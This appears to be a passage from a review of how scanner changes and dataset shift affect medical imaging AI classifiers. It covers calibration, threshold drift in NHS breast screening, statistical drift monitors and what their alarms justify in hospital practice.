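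The labels differed between hospitals too. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. The same image could therefore get different labels at different hospitals, so P(y|x) changed for a reason unrelated to the pixels.

A detector that flags images from unfamiliar sources doesn't help at the hospitals where the network learned its shortcut. If Mount Sinai began to X-ray many healthy outpatients, a smaller share of its X-rays would show pneumonia, and the network would overestimate the rate even though every image came from a familiar machine.

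### Separating the machine from the hospital

Measuring the effect of image differences alone requires a test in which the source of an image is unrelated to its label. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with chest radiographs from two Spanish hospitals. Every training and test set was half COVID-19 images and half images of healthy lungs, so recognising the hospital or machine could not help the network.

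They trained the network on 300 images from one Fujifilm model at the first hospital, then tested it on four sets of 94 images.

| Test images | What differs from the training images | Drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Same Fujifilm model, second hospital | Hospital | 0.098 |
| Carestream machine, second hospital | Hospital, image processing | 0.189 |
| GE machine, second hospital | Hospital, image processing, response function | 0.335 |

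A response function is the rule a machine uses to turn X-ray intensity into pixel values. X-rays weaken exponentially as they pass through tissue, so each equal addition of tissue changes the grey level by the same amount with a logarithmic response, but not with a linear one. The Fujifilm and Carestream machines use a logarithmic response. The GE machine uses a linear one, and the network did no better than guessing on its images.

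Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues conclude that the response function was the main obstacle. The evidence is weak, since the study included only one GE model and its image processing also differed. The three steps in the table are also fairly similar in size, at 0.098, 0.091 and 0.146. Even with the same machine model, the score fell by almost 0.1 at the second hospital, where the test patients' median age was 68, compared with 61.

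They also replaced about a third of the Fujifilm training images with GE images. This lowered the AUC on the first hospital's images by 0.080, and heat maps showed the network responding to areas outside the lungs. Mixing images from different machines in the training data is a common remedy for scanner differences, but with only 300 images, the network may have had too few examples of each kind.

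A new scanner harms performance much more in some tasks than in others. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that performance dropped in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners. On average, the loss was worst for MRI, moderate for X-ray and minimal for CT. But Vasiliuk and colleagues, in the segmentation tests described in the previous section, found the opposite, a severe loss on chest CT and almost none on brain MRI. The type of imaging is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular model will work well on a new scanner.

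### The same tissue on several scanners

Pathologists can compare scanners without differences between patients, because they can scan the same glass slide on any number of machines. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues scanned breast-cancer slides from 384 patients on five machines for *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which gave 1,920 images. Two of the machines were the same Hamamatsu model, and their images look identical to the eye.

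The study tested 14 networks that turn slide images into features. Most were pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides and reused for many tasks. The researchers trained small models on each network's features to predict tumour grade and the status of three routine biomarkers, using a separate collection of slides from more than 40 sites.

The AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the condition. Calibration depended on the scanner, so a threshold chosen on one machine would classify patients differently on another. None of the 14 networks was reliably robust, and neither larger networks nor more training slides solved the problem. The networks trained on images together with text seemed the most robust, but they were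 not among the best at the prediction tasks.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the same weakness, covering laboratory procedures as well as scanners. The 2026 journal version reports deficits in all 20 models tested.

Two other studies that also rescanned the same slides found much less trouble:

- *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared AI grades of prostate tissue across three scanners. Agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect averaged 0.956 for the best of three models. It was 0.905 and 0.929 for models built on UNI and Virchow2, two of the networks in Thiringer and colleagues' comparison. Most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and the others mostly moved by one grade.
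- *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* (2026) tested a model that outlines tumours. Its average overlap with the correct outline ranged only from 82.9% to 84.6% across five scanners.

These results are compatible with a shift in calibration. A small shift in a model's scores changes only the answers that were close to a threshold, and the scores for a clear tumour region or a typical grade are far from one. Thiringer and colleagues measured the probabilities directly, so the same shift is visible for every patient.

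Scanning the same slides on several machines can also help to correct a model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses these matched images to fine-tune foundation models.

### Simulating a scanner

Repeated mammograms on different machines would expose women to extra radiation, so researchers usually test robustness by corrupting existing images. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, compared that practice with simulated scanner changes. Their method has four steps:

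1. They train a generative model, a hierarchical VAE, on images labelled with the scanner that made them.
2. The model converts a given image into hidden variables that should describe the patient's anatomy.
3. They replace the scanner label with that of another machine.
4. The model generates a new image from the same hidden variables, to show roughly what the other machine would have recorded.

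In the mammography experiment, researchers trained classifiers to sort breast density into four categories, using images from one machine model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. They tested the classifiers on real images from three other machines and on the original test images altered with five standard corruptions of contrast, brightness, gamma, sharpness and blur.

Judging by the corruptions, performance would hardly change, but it fell substantially on real images from other machines, by an amount that depended on the machine. Simulated scanner changes matched the direction of the real change in performance in 26 of the 27 combinations of classifier and machine (96%), but predicted its size less reliably. The table shows the average error in predicting the change in AUC.

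| Real machine | Best standard corruption | Simulated scanner change |
|---|---|---|
| Senograph 2000D | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The simulation clearly outperformed the corruptions on only one of the three machines. The 96% is also less impressive if performance fell in nearly every case, because always predicting a fall would do as well.

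The chest X-ray experiment was a harder test of whether the simulation could predict the direction of a change in performance. Pneumonia classifiers did worse when moved from one manufacturer's scanners to another's and better when moved the opposite way, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly every time. The correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best standard corruption. A new scanner can therefore improve a classifier's performance, which tests on blurred or noisy images would rarely show.

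The generative model was trained on images from all the machines it simulated, so it could not have predicted the effect of a machine that nobody had used yet. But it does not need diagnoses for those images, so a hospital could test a classifier on a new scanner before confirming any outcomes. The experiments on real machines compared different women, matched only on breast density, so some of the measured drop may come from differences between the patients.

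### Breast screening in the NHS

The clearest evidence from a working health service is about a Google system that reads mammograms. In the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, and many services send disagreements to a panel. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the system as a replacement for the second reader.

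The researchers began with past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and checked for cancers over the following 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer and cleared 94.3% of the women without it. The first human reader flagged 43.7% and cleared 95.2%. Both detection rates look low because the cancers include ones that nobody found until years later.

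The AI performed similarly on machines from Hologic, GE and Siemens, but among Hologic machines it recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. The paper's discussion calls this a doubling, but the figures give a factor of 1.7. A check that grouped images by manufacturer would have missed this difference, though the scanner may not account for all of it because the two machines were used on different women.

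In the winter of 2023–24, the team ran the AI silently at 12 sites in London, where it read new mammograms from 9,266 women as they arrived, without affecting their care. The team had set each service's operating point from historical images. After about two weeks, they found that the AI was flagging far more women for recall than the first readers were, and raised the threshold.

| | AI, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
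|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was for the AI to recall at most two percentage points more than the first reader. Service 1 just reached it, and Service 2 was still 5.3 points above. The excess recalls did not show up in the AI's AUC for individual breasts, which was 0.98 in the silent trial, the same as in the older data when the researchers applied the same short follow-up.

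A new scanner is only one possible cause of the extra recalls in London. Kelly and colleagues count eight years between the tuning data and the trial, from 2016 to 2023. Machines changed in that time, but so did the human readers, who recalled fewer healthy women, especially at Service 2. The mix of women also changed, even within the trial, where cancer was more common after the threshold change than before it. The comparison between the two Hologic models is therefore better evidence about scanners than the London figures are.

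### Why the ranking survives and the threshold fails

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas recall depends on how many scores pass a fixed number. Suppose that the AI's scores for healthy women follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold 1.53 above their mean recalls 6.3% of them. If the newer machine raises every score by 0.3, the same threshold is only 1.23 above the mean and recalls 10.9%. A shift of less than a third of a standard deviation is therefore enough to produce the whole difference between the two Hologic models. (This ignores women with cancer, who are under 2% of the total.)

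Suppose that women with cancer score 2.9 higher on average, with the same spread. The AUC is then Φ(2.9/√2), or 0.98. Adding 0.3 to every score keeps every pair of women in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. In a pool with half of the images from each machine, the AUC falls from 0.980 to 0.979.

The extra recalls amount to 46 per 1,000 women. Kelly and colleagues use an estimate that one panel decision takes as long as five ordinary readings. If every extra recall went to the panel, those decisions would take as long as 230 of the 1,000 readings that the AI was supposed to save.

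A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous. If the machine lowered every score by 0.3, the share of cancers above the threshold would fall from 91% to 86%. A screening service might not learn of the missed cancers for years, and the drop in recall to 3.4% might look like an improvement.

In this example, an alarm on individual images would hardly help, because the AI's score distinguishes a healthy woman's image on the new machine from one on the old machine with an AUROC of only 0.58. Counting recalls works much better. Among 1,000 women, the expected number of recalls rises from 63 to 109, while random variation is only about 10 in either direction.

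Moving the threshold corrects a uniform shift in scores, though a service with both machines would need a separate threshold for each. It cannot fix a classifier that no longer ranks cases reliably, like the COVID-19 network on GE images. Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds can compensate for moderate drift, but that larger changes in imaging may require retraining.

Thresholds can also fail for reasons unrelated to the scanner. Zech and colleagues measured calibration slopes, which equal 1 when predicted risks match the real ones, and found values from 0.047 to 10.4 across hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. They chose a new threshold for each test set to catch 95% of pneumonias. A hospital can do that only after collecting diagnoses for its own images.

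### Monitoring in routine use

The London team noticed the problem because human readers were judging the same mammograms. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that this check disappears if AI reports normal X-rays without a human reader, which UK law does not currently allow. They list changes in imaging hardware among the causes of drift and suggest that radiologists keep reading a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal.

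*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The system raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or an imaging setting falls outside the range seen before. It gets this information from the image files' metadata, not the pixels.

Through much of 2024, an algorithm that outlines the arteries supplying the brain failed more and more often. When it failed, staff had to draw the outlines by hand, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Individual error reports showed no pattern, but a yearly review found that many failures were on images from new photon-counting CT scanners, which use a different kind of X-ray detector. The algorithm worked well on some images from those scanners.

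The real causes were very large images and very thin slices, both common on the new scanners. The team stopped sending to the algorithm any images that were larger than 512 × 512 pixels or had slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model. A rule that rejected every image from the new scanners would have discarded usable images.

Other failures involved no unusual images. One algorithm's weekly runs dropped to zero because someone had changed the text description attached to a type of MRI scan, and the software that selects images for the algorithm no longer recognised it. An outlier detector examines only the images that reach it, so it would have missed this failure.

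Cook and colleagues report experience rather than a controlled test, and most of their examples are technical failures that produce no output. Plausible wrong answers are harder to catch. To find them, the clinic relies on staff reports and, for three algorithms, on comparisons with outlines that people have corrected.

### What a new scanner requires

In *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*, Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) draw on practice at the Geneva University Hospitals laboratory, which processes more than 230,000 slides a year. They treat a new scanner model as a "major change" that calls for comprehensive revalidation of the AI tools that use its images. Replacing a scanner with another of the same model needs only a lighter check that colours and the tools' outputs remain stable.

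Where possible, they recommend processing some slides on both the old system and the new one and comparing the tool's final results. The threshold example suggests that comparing the raw scores would also help. If the new scanner shifts scores enough to change 4.6% of results, only about five of 100 rescanned slides would have a different result, which could pass for ordinary variation. But nearly all 100 scores would move in the same direction.

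The hospital's own tool finds *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, on stained slides. Before approval, it had to reach the same conclusion on both scanner models in use, and it did. Staff now recheck four slides per scanner model every quarter and after events such as a scanner software update. A check of four slides would detect a 4.6% change in results only about 17% of the time, so the laboratory also continuously tracks the tool's scores and its ratio of positive to negative results.

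Janowczyk and colleagues say that when results drift, a laboratory should first correct the staining or scanning, because changing the algorithm may create a new version that needs validating again. This advice is hard to reconcile with the London trial, where the remedy was to move the threshold after two weeks. A laboratory can often adjust its stains, but a screening service that has bought new mammography machines cannot make them produce images like those from the old ones.

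US guidance on monitoring AI medical devices is not yet final. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. According to MedTech Dive, the draft covers monitoring after a device enters use, and the agency plans to finalise it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance is among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. An FDA agenda lists the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) also asks for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

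A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe future updates when it applies for approval and then make them without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the device must remain safe and effective, and that the final August 2025 guidance on these plans for AI devices is nonbinding. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, advises companies to identify foreseeable updates early and carry them out exactly as planned.

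New mammography machines are foreseeable, so a plan could in principle specify how to reset the threshold for each new machine model, including how many women to sample and which recall rate to aim for. Kelly and colleagues mention such plans as support for the continuous monitoring they consider necessary.

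## Tests of whether a shift alarm means harm

A monitor that compares batches of images can detect changes too small to see in any one image. In the NHS mammography example, a small rise in every score was barely noticeable in single images but clearly increased the number of recalls. But the same sensitivity means that a batch test also detects changes that don't harm the classifier.

### How a batch test works

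A shift monitor compares a reference window, for example 200 images from the period when the hospital validated its classifier, with a window of recent images. A typical monitor works in four steps:

1. A network turns each image into a list of numbers. A feature monitor uses a network's internal features, and an output monitor uses the classifier's own outputs.
2. The monitor computes one statistic that measures how far apart the two windows are.
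3. It pools the 400 images, splits them at random into two groups of 200 and computes the statistic again. Doing this 999 times gives the range of values that chance alone produces.
4. If b of the random splits give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + 999). A p-value below 0.05 usually raises an alarm.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. A common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

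MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are images from the reference window, y and y′ are recent images, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. If both windows come from the same source, images from different windows are as similar as images from the same window, so the terms cancel on average.

Two other tests are common. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a single output on reference and recent images. A monitor with 14 outputs runs it 14 times and needs a stricter significance threshold, usually 0.05/14. A classifier-based test trains a new network to tell reference images from recent ones, and raises an alarm if the network beats chance on images it wasn't trained on. Zech and colleagues' network, which identified the hospital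 almost perfectly, would have set off such an alarm.

Suppose a new scanner shifts one feature by 0.3 standard deviations. With 200 images in each window, the gap between the two averages is three standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.003. With 4,000 images in each window, even a shift of 0.05 standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.025. A small p-value is therefore strong evidence that something changed, but it does not measure how large the change is or show whether it affects a diagnosis.

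### A changed mix of familiar images

Some shifts can be detected only by looking at many images together. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) trained a network on all ten handwritten digits, then showed it only fives. They tested ODIN, a detector that refines MSP by slightly altering each image. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary digits, ODIN flagged 4% of the fives, and its AUROC was 0.44. When the network was trained only on the other nine digits, ODIN flagged 80% of the fives, with an AUROC of 0.96.

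If a network trained on all ten digits receives a batch of ten fives, each image is ordinary, so a detector that judges images singly is right to accept it. The batch is unusual because ten digits drawn at random from the training data would all be fives only about one time in ten billion. Koch and colleagues call this a subgroup shift. A hospital could cause one by validating a classifier on adults of all ages and then using it mainly on elderly patients.

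In a follow-up study, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) trained a tumour classifier on lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, then treated each hospital in turn as the only source of new images. A classifier-based test detected all five changes very reliably. The tumour classifier's accuracy was 86.0% overall, but it was higher at three of the hospitals (92.6%, 88.9% and 92.5%) and lower at the other two (83.0% and 75.9%), so an alarm would have accompanied higher accuracy in three of the five cases.

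Another of their experiments used 130,576 retinal photographs. The classifier graded diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, with 86.8% overall accuracy. The table shows how often the classifier-based test raised an alarm when the recent window contained only one kind of patient or image.

| Recent window contains only | Grading accuracy | Alarms, 30 images | Alarms, 100 images | Alarms, 500 images |
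|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | 84.5% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 84.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Women | 87.9% | 28% | 78% | 100% |

The change to women-only images slightly improved accuracy, yet with 500 images it always raised an alarm. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's outputs did not detect the change, which was more useful here because accuracy had not fallen.

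The test needs more images than the table shows, because its network must first learn from examples of the new mix. When Koch and colleagues cut the training images to 1%, the test still detected the change in image quality in 72% of windows of 100 images.

### COVID-19 and a stable AUROC

Real drift can also leave the usual measure of performance unchanged. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their classifier predicted 14 findings. Their monitor combined the classifier's outputs with features from another network and used an MMD test to compare samples of 500 images taken at different times.

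The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 and the end of the first wave, each with some delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed. Radiologists could easily see the shift, because a previously uncommon pattern of lung opacities had become frequent and fewer patients were coming in with other diseases.

The classifier may have been harmed even though its average AUROC stayed stable. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not measure whether the classifier recognised it. Software had also extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such labels less accurate. Averaging can also hide failures on single findings. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for single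 findings were more sensitive.

It took 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 to trigger the monitor's alarm, but 30% more patients over 65. With windows of 500 images, no increase in the share of men gave a p-value below 0.1. With windows of 4,000 images, it took an increase of 40%, and a small radiology provider might need months to collect that many chest X-rays.

A shift alarm can still be useful when measured accuracy looks stable, because the sample used to measure it may be out of date. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks its model on 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients once had that mix. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's false-positive rate is 8% for men and 20% for women. The hospital would measure an overall rate of 9.2%. If its patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the hospital will still measure 9.2% until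 it changes the sample.

### A feature change that alters no output

Kore and colleagues could not be sure whether the drift they detected was harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) instead constructed changes that are harmless by design. They used two published chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, both large American collections, and took test images from a third source, the NIH's ChestX-ray14.

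Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 features, h, and computes its outputs from them with one last layer:

z = Wh + b

W is a table of weights with one row per output. Any feature change δ for which Wδ = 0 leaves every output as it was, and the set of all such changes is the null space of W. To find one, Badea and colleagues took a direction v in which the features vary strongly and removed the part that affects the outputs:

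v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which exists even for matrices with no ordinary inverse. Suppose a classifier has two features and one output, h₁ + h₂, so W = (1, 1). For v = (3, 1), Wv is 4 and WWᵀ is 2, so the part to remove is (2, 2) and v_null is (1, −1). Adding v_null raises the first feature by 1 and lowers the second by 1, so the output stays the same.

The published classifiers have 18 outputs, but seven have weights so close to zero that they are effectively switched off. The other 11 depend on only 11 of the 1,024 independent feature directions, so changes along the remaining 1,013, called the null space, don't affect the outputs. The team tested this by adding null-space changes of three sizes to the features of 2,000 images in each of the two classifiers. In all six tests, no output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

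The feature monitor, an MMD test on the 64 main directions of variation in the features, raised an alarm in all six tests. The output monitor, an MMD test on the classifier's outputs for five findings, raised none. Both results were correct, because the features had changed but the classifier's outputs had not.

The team then altered the images in ten ways, including changing the brightness or contrast, adding noise, blurring, rotating and covering the centre. They applied each alteration at three strengths, which made 60 tests across the two classifiers. They later repeated the experiment with two other networks, ConvNeXtV2 and MobileViT.

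| Test | Original classifiers: feature alarms | Original classifiers: output alarms | Other networks: feature alarms | Other networks: output alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 58 of 60 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | 57 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Feature changes that alter no output | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Feature changes that raise all five outputs equally | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | All 4 of the larger ones |

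With unaltered images in both windows, no monitor raised more than two alarms in 30 tests, about what a 5% threshold should give.

The last row shows that a feature monitor is not always the more sensitive of the two. In the other networks, it missed every change that shifted the outputs. It also ignores all but 64 directions, and when Badea and colleagues placed a change entirely outside those directions, it raised no alarm in six tests.

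Altered images fall between the two constructed cases. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the feature change (measured as squared length) lay in directions that cannot affect the classifier's five outputs. The other 13% lay in the five directions that can, about 26 times the share expected from a change in a random direction. Changes in image quality therefore affect the outputs, but most of the feature change that a monitor detects does not.

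### Which signals predicted a worse score

Whether a change counts as harmful depends on the measure of performance. Badea and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the finding is present and 0 if not), so a lower score is better. They also measured the drop in AUC.

Each signal was tested on whether it could predict the harm without labels for the altered images. For each signal, a simple regression was fitted to the signal and harm under nine kinds of alteration in one classifier, then used to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other classifier. The table gives the prediction error divided by that of a baseline that always predicts the average harm seen in training, so values below 1 are better than the baseline.

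| Signal | Error in predicting Brier harm | Error in predicting AUC loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probability | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Shift in average raw output | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| MMD on raw outputs | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Shift in average features | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 0.57 |

For the Brier score, only the first three signals reliably beat both this baseline and a second one based on the strength of the alteration; the two feature signals did not. The probability signal succeeded partly because the Brier score is itself computed from the probabilities.

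The ranking reverses for AUC loss, with MMD on features the best predictor and the shift in average probability worse than the baseline. Raising every raw output by the same amount changes the probabilities but, as with the mammography scores, not the AUC. The three MMD signals and the shift in average features scored almost the same, between 0.57 and 0.60, and only the two averages computed from the classifier's outputs did clearly worse. The AUC results are only descriptive, since the team planned its significance tests for the Brier score alone.

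Some detectable changes even helped. In 22 of the 60 tests with altered images, the classifier's calibration improved.

The study has two serious limitations. Its written plan required an average AUC of at least 0.75 on the unaltered images, but the classifiers scored 0.733 and 0.714. The plan didn't say what to do if both failed, and Badea and colleagues decided to keep them after seeing the scores. A stronger classifier might give a different ranking of the signals. The other two networks scored 0.765 and 0.772, but the team added them after the main analysis and tested them on the same images. The null-space result doesn't depend on accuracy, because it follows from the algebra of the last layer.

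The alterations were also synthetic, and Stammel and colleagues found with mammograms that blurring an image in software poorly reproduces the effect of a new scanner. The figures of 97% and 52% therefore describe this set of alterations, and hospitals should not expect the same rates.

### Identifying which shift occurred

The right response to an output alarm depends on its cause. Under prevalence shift, a disease becomes more or less common but each disease looks the same, so P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays fixed. Under acquisition shift, the images change. Either shift can raise a classifier's average score.

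If pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% of a hospital's chest X-rays, its odds rise from 0.04/0.96 to 0.20/0.80, a factor of six. The standard correction multiplies the odds in every prediction by six, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 40%. This is right if pneumonia has become more common. If a new scanner has raised the scores and the rate is still 4%, the correction inflates risks that were already too high.

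In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) try to tell, without new labels, whether a shift comes from a change in disease prevalence or in the images themselves. They first check for any shift by combining a feature test and an output test. If they find one, they estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs and resample the reference images to match. If the feature difference then disappears, the cause was prevalence. If it remains, the images have changed, and the disappearance of an output difference after resampling indicates that prevalence has changed too.

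The two tests complement each other. On mammograms from several scanners, with windows of 250 examinations, the output test detected only 25% of the scanner changes, while feature tests based on trained networks detected at least 80%. The output test was clearly better at detecting changes in prevalence. The best features came from networks trained without labels, even when the networks were trained only on everyday photographs. Features from the diagnostic classifier were worse at detecting a change in the ratio of men to women, presumably because the classifier had learned to discard information that did not help the diagnosis.

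With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. It correctly identified 89% of scanner changes with 500 images, or with 250 examinations for mammograms. Roschewitz and colleagues used real images but made the shifts by changing the proportions of scanners or patients in each window.

The hardest case is a scanner that raises all the scores, since this can look like a rise in prevalence, and the method might report a mixed shift when only the scanner had changed. The mammogram tests probably contain few such cases, because their scanner changes rarely moved the outputs enough to trigger the output test. The method also cannot tell a new scanner from a new group of patients, so a hospital would need the image files' metadata to distinguish them.

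A related approach works on single scans. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (Le, Tran and Le, 2026) tests whether a change in image style would alter a network's outline of a brain tumour. The method replaces the average and spread of the network's internal features with values from four training scans and measures how much the outline moves. Averaged over four combinations of training and test data, this measure identified the worst 20% of outlines with an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.836 for the network's own uncertainty and 0.891 for the two combined. A scan from an unfamiliar machine raises no alarm if its outline doesn't move. But the swapped values also carry some information about the disease, so an outline can move for reasons other than the scanner.

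### Measuring errors instead of shifts

A monitor cannot rule out harm without labels. Suppose a classifier flags 10 of every 100 patients as having pneumonia, and 9 of those 10 have it. On a new scanner it still flags 10, but only 3 have it. If the distribution of scores stays the same, a monitor that tracks only the classifier's outputs cannot detect the change.

The direct way to tell whether a shift is harmful is to track the model's error rate. According to Badea and colleagues, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas does this for a model in use, which requires that somebody can observe the errors. A hospital would need correct diagnoses for at least a sample of recent patients. Getting them might take days for pneumonia and can take years for breast screening.

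Amoukou and colleagues, in Badea and colleagues' account, do not need recent labels. They train a second model to estimate how wrong the classifier is on each image. With a separate set of labelled images, they choose a cut-off above which an image counts as a probable error, while limiting the share of wrong selections. They then track how many new images exceed it. The method assumes that the error estimates remain valid after the shift.

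Badea and colleagues built a simplified version with gradient-boosted trees. It explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors between images and predicted Brier harm no better than the baseline. They regard this as a test of their weak error estimator, not of the method.

Amoukou and colleagues' method also limits false alarms under repeated checking. A hospital that runs an ordinary test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. Industrial quality control has long used control charts to limit such false alarms. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends them for medical AI, with limits that separate ordinary variation from a change with a specific cause.

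FAMOS, a trial system in the NHS, uses such charts. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray products on past images at two NHS trusts, and each trust kept its images on site. The system monitors the images, the products' outputs and how often human readers accept those outputs.

For the outputs, it estimates the probability of a positive result from the patient's age and sex. It then keeps a running sum, scoring each result by comparing this probability with what it would be if the odds of a positive had doubled. When the expected rate is 10%, each positive result adds 0.60 to the sum and each negative subtracts 0.10. If nothing has changed, the sum falls by about 2.6 per 100 images. If the odds have doubled, it rises by about 3.1 per 100 images and eventually crosses the alarm limit. A second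 chart looks for a halving of the odds.

At the first trust, the charts signalled a change for three findings in one product and one finding in the other. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because Luis and colleagues set a 5% false-alarm rate for each chart and did not correct for the number of charts.

The image monitor flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, and 66 of those (85%, though the article says 90%) had a visible cause such as poor positioning, an implant or an artefact. The number flagged is not evidence of drift, because the monitor's threshold was set using the same 898 images, to flag a little under 10% of them.

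At the second trust, readers accepted about 70% of the products' results at the start and, according to the fitted trend, about 83% after ten sessions. At the first trust, acceptance stayed near 72%. The increase could mean that readers had learned when to trust the products or that they had stopped checking carefully. Without correct diagnoses, FAMOS cannot distinguish these explanations, and Luis and colleagues could not connect any alarm to an error. They also lost the second trust's image and output data, which the system deleted after 30 days.

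### What an alarm justifies

A feature alarm without an output alarm is a reason to investigate. Badea and colleagues suggest checking the acquisition settings, image processing, data source and mix of machines, but advise against withdrawing the classifier on this evidence alone. Kore and colleagues would also use such an alarm to decide when to pay for new labels, so that a hospital doesn't have to label images continuously.

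An output alarm is a stronger reason to label a sample of recent images, but it does not by itself justify recalibration. Recalibrating is appropriate when the labels show that the classifier still ranks patients correctly and only its probabilities or threshold are off. Correcting for prevalence also requires evidence that the disease has become more common. If the ranking has failed, as it did for the COVID-19 network on GE images, the hospital should stop using the classifier on those images. Returning to an earlier software version helps only if an update caused the problem.

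A monitor may raise an alarm well before the hospital has enough confirmed cases to know whether the classifier is missing more of them. When 4% of chest X-rays show pneumonia, a window of 500 images contains about 20 cases. If the share the classifier detects drops from 90% to 70%, it finds about 14 of them instead of 18, a difference only two or three times the variation expected by chance. Until enough cases are confirmed, the hospital can have a radiologist read every image from the affected scanner, if the harm from a missed case justifies the extra readings.
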